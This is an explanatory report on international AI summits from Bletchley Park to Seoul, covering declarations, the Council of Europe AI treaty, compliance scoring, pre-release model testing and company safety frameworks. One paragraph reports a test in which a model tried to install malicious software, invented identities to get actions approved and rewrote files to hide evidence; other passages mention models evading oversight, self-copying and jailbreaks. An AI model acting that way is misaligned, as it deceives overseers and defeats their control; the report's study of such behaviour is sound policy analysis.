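# What international AI summits have produced, and what a city-hosted "civilisation leap forum" could add

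## What AI summits are and how to judge what they produce

An AI summit is a meeting at which heads of government or their ministers discuss artificial intelligence, usually with company executives, researchers and campaigners. The best-known series of these meetings began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. The series has no charter or permanent secretariat. A government offers to host, picks the theme, draws up the guest list and then hands over to the next host. According to cash.ch (2026), a Swiss financial news site, four countries have hosted so far and Switzerland will be the fifth.

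| Date | City | Official name | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Milton Keynes | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India AI Impact Summit | India |
| June 2027 | Geneva | AI summit (planned) | Switzerland |

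Many other bodies now convene AI meetings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly six weeks in mid-2026 in which the G7 (seven rich democracies plus the European Union) met AI executives in France, the United Nations gathered its 193 member states in Geneva, the UN's telecommunications agency ran its own summit there, and China prepared its yearly conference in Shanghai. The convener largely determines who attends. A host country can choose not to invite a rival, whereas the UN has to invite every member.

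### How the text gets written

Leaders seldom draft the texts they endorse. In the G7, each leader appoints a personal representative, known as a sherpa, and the sherpas and ministers do most of the bargaining beforehand. The host typically circulates a draft, and the other delegations send back changes until nobody objects or time runs out. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's two-day session in Geneva followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions.

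When a text needs consensus, any participant can hold it up, so drafters keep weakening it to win agreement. IEJ's *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026), a South African study of the declaration that the G20 group of large economies adopted in 2025, treats this trade-off as one of the main lessons of the negotiations. A host can also present a text for signature and let unwilling participants stay out, which keeps the wording stronger but reduces the number of signatories.

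Much of the negotiation at summits is over verbs. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a University of Toronto rulebook for people who check summit promises, sorts verbs by whether they signal a promise. "Commit", "pledge" and "agree" do, "encourage", "promote" and "support" sometimes do, and "welcome" and "urge" do not. So leaders who "commit to" fund research on AI safety have made a promise, but leaders who only "welcome" it have not.

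### What a summit can produce

The most common product of an AI summit is a declaration, which governments endorse at the meeting but which is not legally binding. A government that ignores one risks little beyond some embarrassment.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Company commitments matter in AI because companies build the systems and could change their practices without waiting for legislation. But outsiders can usually check only what a company chooses to publish.

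Some meetings create or announce a new institution. An AI safety institute, for instance, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Another example is the AI for Good Global Commission, which dates from July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a body of about 44 members that brings together heads of state, UN officials and technology executives. Institutions have staff and a schedule, so they can keep working after the meeting ends. But a signed founding agreement does not guarantee that they will, and an institution can exist only on paper for years.

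A commissioned report is a different sort of product because it contains no call for action. The UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first report in July 2026, and its co-chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Such a report is worth commissioning if later negotiators rely on it.

Pledges of money are harder to verify than they look, because it matters where the money comes from as well as whether it arrives. After a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, a United States initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, the State Department invited bids for about three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each. Tanner and colleagues note that the money for these grants was repurposed from an earlier American law on semiconductors. The grants may be well spent, but the summit did not produce new money for them.

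### A binding treaty: the Council of Europe's convention

Treaties are the only output that creates legal duties, and AI has one prominent example. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that drafting took two years and involved the 46 members, the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

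A state signs a treaty to express support and becomes a party by ratifying it, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty binds its parties once it is in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe; the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Of these signatories, only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

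The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and as of October 2026 it is not in force anywhere.

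Even in force, the convention would cover less than the word "binding" suggests. Article 3 requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of the EU, 2024). For all other private activity, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it chooses how. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the main chapters to private actors, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect, which seems right because private companies build the largest models.

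Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026; in Hungarian, roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep") reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that for now functions as a signal. By signing, a government gains a reputation for backing AI rules based on human rights and can put off the domestic work. Signing still has some legal effect, because the general law of treaties forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending. If the convention enters into force, the parties would also meet regularly and could interpret the text and monitor how states carry it out. Portfolio suggests that this prospect is one reason for governments' caution.

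### Civilisation-level change, and a forum about it

Most of these outputs deal with fairly narrow questions, such as how to test a model or who pays for a data centre. Some people expect AI to bring a civilisation-level transition, which is a change in how humanity as a whole lives, works or governs itself, on a scale comparable to industrialisation or larger. Industrialisation moved most people in the countries it reached off the land, reshaped families and schools, and changed which states could dominate others. No single ministry was in charge of it, and a summit of digital ministers is not well suited to discussing a change of that kind.

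The "civilisation leap forum" is a proposal for a forum, hosted by one city, on civilisation-level transitions brought about by AI. No event by that name appears to have taken place. A city cannot ratify a treaty or commit its national government to anything, but it could host a declaration, commission a report or fund a small permanent office. The record of existing summits gives some idea of how useful each of these would be.

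### Four questions to put to any summit

What did the participants agree? Who signed? What did the signatories do afterwards? And would they have done it without the meeting?

The first two mostly take patient reading. For the second, a long list of signatories can mislead. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China. A text on the most capable models that has 60 signatures but lacks those two countries' misses most of what it is meant to cover. The same 60 signatures might be enough for a text on capacity-building or AI in schools.

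The third question takes more work to answer. The most systematic attempt comes from Toronto's G7 Research Group, a network of academics, students and professionals that has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit promises. Sister groups do the same for the G20 and for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Their regular reports don't cover the AI summits, but the same method would apply.

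Analysts first search the summit documents for commitments. Under the manual, a commitment must be discrete, precise, politically binding, future-oriented and collectively agreed, so a hope for "prosperity" does not count. They then pick a manageable sample, write down in advance what would count as compliance, and search public sources for what each member did between the end of one summit and the start of the next. Each member receives +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the commitment. A member also receives −1 if a thorough search finds no evidence either way. To turn an average into a percentage, the groups add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100.

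At the Kananaskis summit in Canada in June 2025, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI (G7, 2025). The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave +1 to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU for this commitment, and 0 to Japan and the United States. The average is +0.75, which converts to a compliance score of 88% ((0.75 + 1) ÷ 2, rounded). The report assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments, and their average score was 80%. The G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* found 70% for 13 commitments.

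These percentages are less strict than exam marks. A score of 0 converts to 50%, so a group of governments that had all merely started work would score 50%. What earns a full score also depends on what the analysts decide to count. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed a promise that AI would foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. It required four "strong actions" for +1, with examples such as running retraining schemes and leading a summit on AI and work. A government could therefore keep the promise partly by leading another summit. Several weak actions, such as attending meetings or voicing support, were enough for a 0. Seven of the eight members got full marks and France got a 0, for an average of 94%.

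Which commitments are assessed matters at least as much. Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) reports that G7 members have complied with their AI commitments at an average of 92%, against 78% for all subjects, and concludes that what leaders promise together "their governments then do back home". Its appendix shows that the 92% is based on four assessed commitments, out of 32 on AI that the leaders made between 2018 and 2023. Six months later, Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) reported 74% compliance with the AI and quantum-computing commitments of the 2018 and 2025 summits, and 91% with a broader group of digital commitments from 2025 alone. Each figure may be correct for the commitments it covers, but none is a general rate of government compliance with AI commitments.

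### Why the fourth question is hard

Kirton's conclusion also treats an answer to the third question as an answer to the fourth. Governments that did what they had promised may have done it for other reasons. The manual requires conscious new effort, but a member that fulfils a commitment by chance can still count as compliant because "strict causality" is not required, although evidence of a causal link adds weight to an action.

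The Kananaskis promise illustrates the problem because its verb is "sustain", so a government with a programme already running could comply largely by continuing it. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists the G7 members' "existing and planned" investments as evidence that they are carrying out the leaders' commitments. Canada's first entry is a $174 million programme over three years. The summit may well have influenced some of that spending, but readers can't tell from the list which part.

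This reflects a selection effect. Officials negotiate the text line by line, and they have every reason to accept promises that match existing plans and strike out burdensome ones. One would therefore expect high compliance whether summits changed behaviour or only wrote down what was going to happen anyway.

The score can also understate a summit's effect. Toronto's analysts count only what governments do from the day after a summit, so they miss anything a government rushed through beforehand to have something to announce. They also miss the effect of two officials meeting at a summit and phoning each other during a later crisis. And nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the Bletchley Park summit.

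Some evidence can still help show whether a summit caused a later policy or institution. A budget line or draft law that predates the summit counts against its influence. A founding document that names the summit as its origin counts in favour, though governments like to please their hosts and the same body might have been set up later without the summit. Comparing signatories with similar states that stayed away gives stronger evidence, if the two groups behaved alike beforehand. Because there have been few summits and many governments act on AI for their own reasons, the answer will usually be a judgement of likelihood. That judgement will be firmer for a new institute with a founding date and a budget than for a shift in national policy.

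## Bletchley Park, 2023: the first AI Safety Summit

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023, on the eve of a meeting with President Biden in Washington. ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he also hoped for a global AI regulator in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. *Sunak Meets with Biden*, an analysis from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, connected his technology agenda with Brexit, which had left Britain outside the council where the United States and the EU discuss technology. The summit produced neither the regulator nor the research centre.

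The UK government held the summit when it did because it wanted governments to talk before the next generation of AI models arrived. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the timing to MPs the week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, then its best model. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do.

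### Who was in the room

The organisers planned for only about 100 participants, and about 150 came. The UK government argued in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that a useful discussion had to be small and focused. It limited the agenda mainly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to two dangers: misuse, such as planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction. The government accepted that bias, misinformation and mass automation also mattered, but thought existing international processes and national policy could handle them better.

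Many people working on those other problems objected. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and several international trade union federations, signed an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published its main passages in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that dwelt on remote existential risks and let the companies that built the systems help shape the rules. They wanted the summit to consider people whom algorithms had fired or unfairly profiled for loans. Start-ups complained that only companies building the largest models were invited.

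Clifford answered that a meeting about frontier risk should include frontier companies, Tech Monitor reported. He denied helping big companies to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He said that companies building potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while those with narrower products should be free to innovate. In its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of pre-summit engagement, the UK government also pointed to 24 events held beforehand with businesses, academics and charities. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who appeared beside Clifford, told MPs that the press had "massively oversold" the split between present-day and existential risks. In one of the summit's opening demonstrations, on bias, researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class.

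These replies are stronger on the summit's topics than on its guests. The agenda did widen over the summer, as Michael Birtwistle told PoliticsHome. He works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had criticised the agenda as too narrow. According to PoliticsHome, the final guest list had 40 technology industry organisations and 46 academic and civil society ones, so industry did not outnumber the other two groups combined. But the 46 include both university departments and campaign groups, and the figure does not show how many guests spoke for workers or for people whom AI had already harmed. The Trades Union Congress, which represents 48 British unions, complained that unions had no proper representation.

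The objection to "speculative" risks has held up less well. In 2026 British government researchers stopped a test of Anthropic's Mythos model after about an hour. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported that the model had tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get its actions approved and rewritten files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions. Researchers had now observed such behaviour in a test, though it fell well short of a catastrophe. The test doesn't answer the complaint about people who lose jobs or loans to an algorithm, which was already happening in 2023.

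China's invitation caused a separate argument. Sunak confirmed it in a speech on 26 October, and China sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, defended the decision by saying that a serious safety strategy had to start with all the leading AI powers. On the second day, ministers from all the attending countries, including China, met in one session, while Sunak chaired another, to which China was not invited, for "like-minded" governments and AI companies. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had planned this from early on and that there had been no disagreement with Beijing. He argued that it made little sense to discuss intrusive security tests together because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and western ones had none inside it. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, replied that the companies' markets could change.

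### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed a common text. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Clifford called the text the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, a question that had been contentious when the talks began.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) starts with familiar concerns such as fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content. It then turns to frontier AI models, where the signatories saw "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.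 In the strongest passage, they said the models' most significant capabilities created "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

That is quite strong for a text that both Washington and Beijing endorsed, but it is milder than what Sunak, the summit's host, was saying at home. In his speech on 26 October, which the forum post *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* summarised, he said there was a risk, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, that humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He added that nobody should lose sleep over it yet. The declaration does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence". Clifford conceded that the drafters had to keep it "relatively high-level" to find common ground.

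The signatories agreed on an agenda of identifying risks of shared concern, building a scientific understanding of them, and developing policies in each country according to the level of risk. Better tests, more public research and more openness from developers would support those policies. The signatories also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

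Very little of this would be easy to check with the Toronto method for scoring summit promises. Most of the commitments are qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate" and "national circumstances", and some use weak verbs such as "encourage". There is no deadline apart from the next meeting, no sum of money, no body to monitor progress and no level of AI capability at which a government must act.

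Participants did discuss firmer measures. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several that they put off to later meetings:

- putting companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing;
- presuming, in some circumstances, that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe;
- letting governments test models during training, before they are finished;
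- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

They also debated open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, without reaching agreement. Supporters value their transparency, while opponents point out that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after releasing it. The list is probably the best guide to what the declaration leaves out, since participants had made these proposals but could not yet agree on them.

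### The institute, the report and the next summits

The most durable result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched at the summit. Until then, the companies had tested their own products, which Sunak called marking their own homework. Clifford gave MPs two reasons for thinking this inadequate. Private companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats needed to test for the worst cases. Competition also shortens testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and would find it much harder to wait that long again.

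The evidence Mian gave suggests that the summit was only part of the reason the institute was created. The institute grew out of a government taskforce that had started about six months earlier under Ian Hogarth. The taskforce already had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and three leading laboratories had agreed over the summer to give it access to their models. The summit gave it a deadline, a new name and a lot of publicity, which may have helped it recruit staff and secure the government's promise to maintain its funding until the end of the decade. Britain would probably have had a similar body without the summit, since the taskforce already had staff and a budget.

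It still exists, now called the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported on the institute's first survey of trends, which drew on two years of testing. The testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours.

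The governments also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which Britain commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months and France agreed to host the next in-person summit, which made Bletchley the first of a series. Clifford said both had accepted on the basis that these would be AI safety summits, although the theme would be "for the hosts".

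### The understanding on testing before release

Sunak announced that governments and companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. Ten countries and the EU took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

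The published statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious than the speech. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and agreed that someone should assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. Developers accepted a responsibility to test, and governments said they "plan" to build their own capacity. No company agreed to give any government a model, and the word "access" does not appear. In the chair's summary from the same day, companies went further and agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Clifford went further still when he told MPs that the companies would work with governments on tests before releasing the next generation, though he also said they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

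In the statement, governments recognised a growing role in arranging outside tests of models "developed within their countries", a phrase that mattered more later than it seemed to then. Most of the companies were American, so the statement, read literally, gave Washington the lead. Britain depended on its own agreements with the laboratories, which it was still negotiating in November 2023. Under the terms Clifford described, the institute would test the version of a model that the public would use, without receiving the full underlying model, and the companies would not use the testers' questions in later versions.

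Disputes over testing began within months. By February 2024 the institute had started testing systems before release, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). Around the same time, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed it to say how long tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. The Verge Today article added that no policy prevented a company from releasing a model that testers had found risky. PoliticsHome had reported the same worry in Parliament after the summit, that "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

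Later in 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter relayed a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before deployment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its strongest model, without allowing time for British tests. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Outsiders have trouble checking such reports because neither the companies nor the institute disclose much about unreleased models.

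Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that politicians had criticised Google over its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its refusal to confirm whether the British institute had taken part in testing. Google then replied that the institute did test its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This confirmed that the tests took place, but not that they came before release, which was the point of the Bletchley understanding.

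By 2026 pre-release testing had become fairly routine, but the American government then interrupted it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, whose director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports about Claude 3. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had gone through British tests before its release.

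On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented this as a reversal in Washington, which British ministers had lobbied for. Narayan cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The arrangement is still voluntary, and the institute can neither approve nor ban a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that Narayan did not name every model under test, so his announcement did not establish whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

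## Seoul, 2024: the safety commitments made by companies

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments signed three texts, and a group of AI developers made a separate set of promises.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science (annexed to the declaration) | 21 May | The same leaders |
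| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 AI developers, later 20 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative |

### What the governments signed

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the ten countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten and the EU had joined the Bletchley understanding on testing new models. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Seoul one. China is not on the ministers' longer list either.

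The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, widening the agenda that Britain had kept narrow six months earlier. They supported creating AI safety institutes and "noted" what the companies had promised. In the annex they declared a shared ambition to build an international network for safety research. Toronto's analysts would not count most of the verbs the leaders used as clear promises.

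The ministers were more specific about danger. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. Their account of loss of control was clearer than the Bletchley Declaration's.

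The countries also planned to work with companies and researchers on the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, which overstates a plan that only aimed to produce proposals. The companies had accepted a deadline for setting their own thresholds.

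### What the companies promised

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The list included a Chinese company, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), although the Chinese government had signed nothing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

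*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered clauses. Under clause I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of outside tests, as appropriate.

Under clause II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. It must explain how it chose them and give examples. The clause does not specify what kind of threshold to use. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares several kinds. A company can set a limit on estimated risk, on the computing power used in training, or on what the model can do. It can also describe a scenario it considers unacceptable and test whether the model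 would help someone bring it about.

For biological risks, most companies have chosen capability thresholds, which are easier to measure than risk and a better proxy for it than computing power. A company might, for instance, set its threshold at a model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Such a threshold defines when the company needs stronger safeguards, but not what chance of an outbreak it would accept once they are in place.

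Clause III requires companies to explain what precautions they will take, including changes to the model's behaviour and protection for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Clause IV requires a process for handling a model whose risk reaches a threshold. Companies may go ahead only if they judge that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold. If no precaution can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

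This is by far the strongest promise in the text. But the company that makes it also chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the precautions are good enough, all without needing any government or outside expert to agree.

In the remaining clauses, companies promised to keep improving their methods (V), assign people and resources to this work (VI), be open about how they carry it out unless disclosure would be dangerous or do commercial harm out of proportion to its benefit (VII), and explain what part outsiders play (VIII). They also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they manage severe risks, by the summit in France, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

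A sentence before the clauses allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided that the companies announce the changes and give reasons. This matters a good deal for what came later. Read literally, it also covers the promise in clause IV not to deploy a dangerous model, so a company could weaken that promise and still claim to be following the agreed procedure.

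### Anthropic's framework, clause by clause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. It had reached version 3.4 by 2026, according to *Published company policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic has scored highest in each of the main independent assessments, so its policy is a reasonable guide to what the commitments look like when a company takes them fairly seriously.

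The fullest recent assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. On clause I, one of its reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for whether models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. Reviewers also found that nobody had independently audited the company's safety evaluations, and that Anthropic had not run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. None of the other eight companies in the index had run one on its flagship model either.

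Reviewers judged the policy's treatment of clause II the most detailed of those they read, with definitions, risk tiers and accounts of how harm might come about. Its thresholds are largely qualitative, however, so an outsider can't easily tell which test result should trigger stronger safeguards. The institute recommended replacing them with numerical ones. Anthropic's precautions under clause III include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The company has a Responsible Scaling Officer, which helps to meet clause VI, and its policy provides for outsiders to check its procedures and review its risk reports, as clause VIII envisages.

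Anthropic has retreated furthest on Clause IV. Its earlier policy committed it to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that pledge with a promise only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

One argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the rivals will soon have the most capable models, and the careful company will have less say in how people use them. Stopping alone may not reduce the danger. But every company in a race can justify continuing by pointing to the others. Clause IV contains no exception for competition, which is when a company would be most tempted to release a model it knew to be dangerous.

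OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. According to the index, OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind's has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its own. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers found no procedure at xAI for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a threshold, which is the main purpose of clause IV.

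### How many companies kept the promise

Publishing a framework on time was the easiest commitment to check. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed in early 2025 that 11 of the 20 signatories had published one. Ten of the 11, including xAI with a draft, were among the original 16 signatories. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI on its devices. The other seven signatories had produced nothing.

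The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, set a stricter test. On 19 February 2025, nine days after its deadline for the companies, it reported that ten of the original 16 had failed to fulfil every component of the commitments in public. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Even the stronger frameworks had vague thresholds that left out some risks.

Late publication added few policies. A later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Nvidia, bringing the number of companies with published policies to 12. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a policy as they had committed to, including all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). The eight apparently include IBM and Samsung, and a more forgiving count would leave those two out,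 making it six.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the contents of the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

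The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied the best practice already in use among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median. The study also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to judge whether a company had kept them.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and graded them in six areas, including safety frameworks. The experts decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Seven of the nine companies had signed the commitments at Seoul. The table compares these seven companies' framework grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December.

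| Seoul signatory | Framework published by July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | No | Not assessed | F |

Anthropic's grade rose in the same half-year that it gave up its pledge to pause. The grade covers the whole document, so it can rise when a framework becomes more detailed, even if the framework's central promise gets weaker. A better grade is therefore poor evidence that a company would stop.

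These grades need some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, although outside experts do the grading. The index also draws on SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so its grades are only partly independent of SaferAI's work. Much of the information comes from the companies, and the institute has no independent way to verify claims such as Anthropic's statement to it that most of its policy was fully in operation.

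Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the two companies in the index that did not sign at Seoul, had no published framework and got a D- and an F. Z.ai and Mistral, which had signed but published nothing, got the same marks. Signing seems to have made very little difference for Z.ai and Mistral. It has not obviously hurt them either, since both kept whatever credit they had gained in May 2024 and the commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

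The summit probably had more effect on companies in the middle of the list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and the drafters of the commitments drew on them, so the summit did not produce those. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) examined nine further policies, and IBM and Samsung had issued documents in response to the commitments. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, for customers or regulators, but it seems unlikely that so many would have finished one by early 2025 without the deadline.

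The idea also had a counterpart in China. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes safety commitments by 17 Chinese AI developers, who promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout development. These commitments make it harder to interpret the three Chinese signatories' silence as a rejection of the whole approach, though the baselines help outsiders only if they are published.

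### From company promises to law

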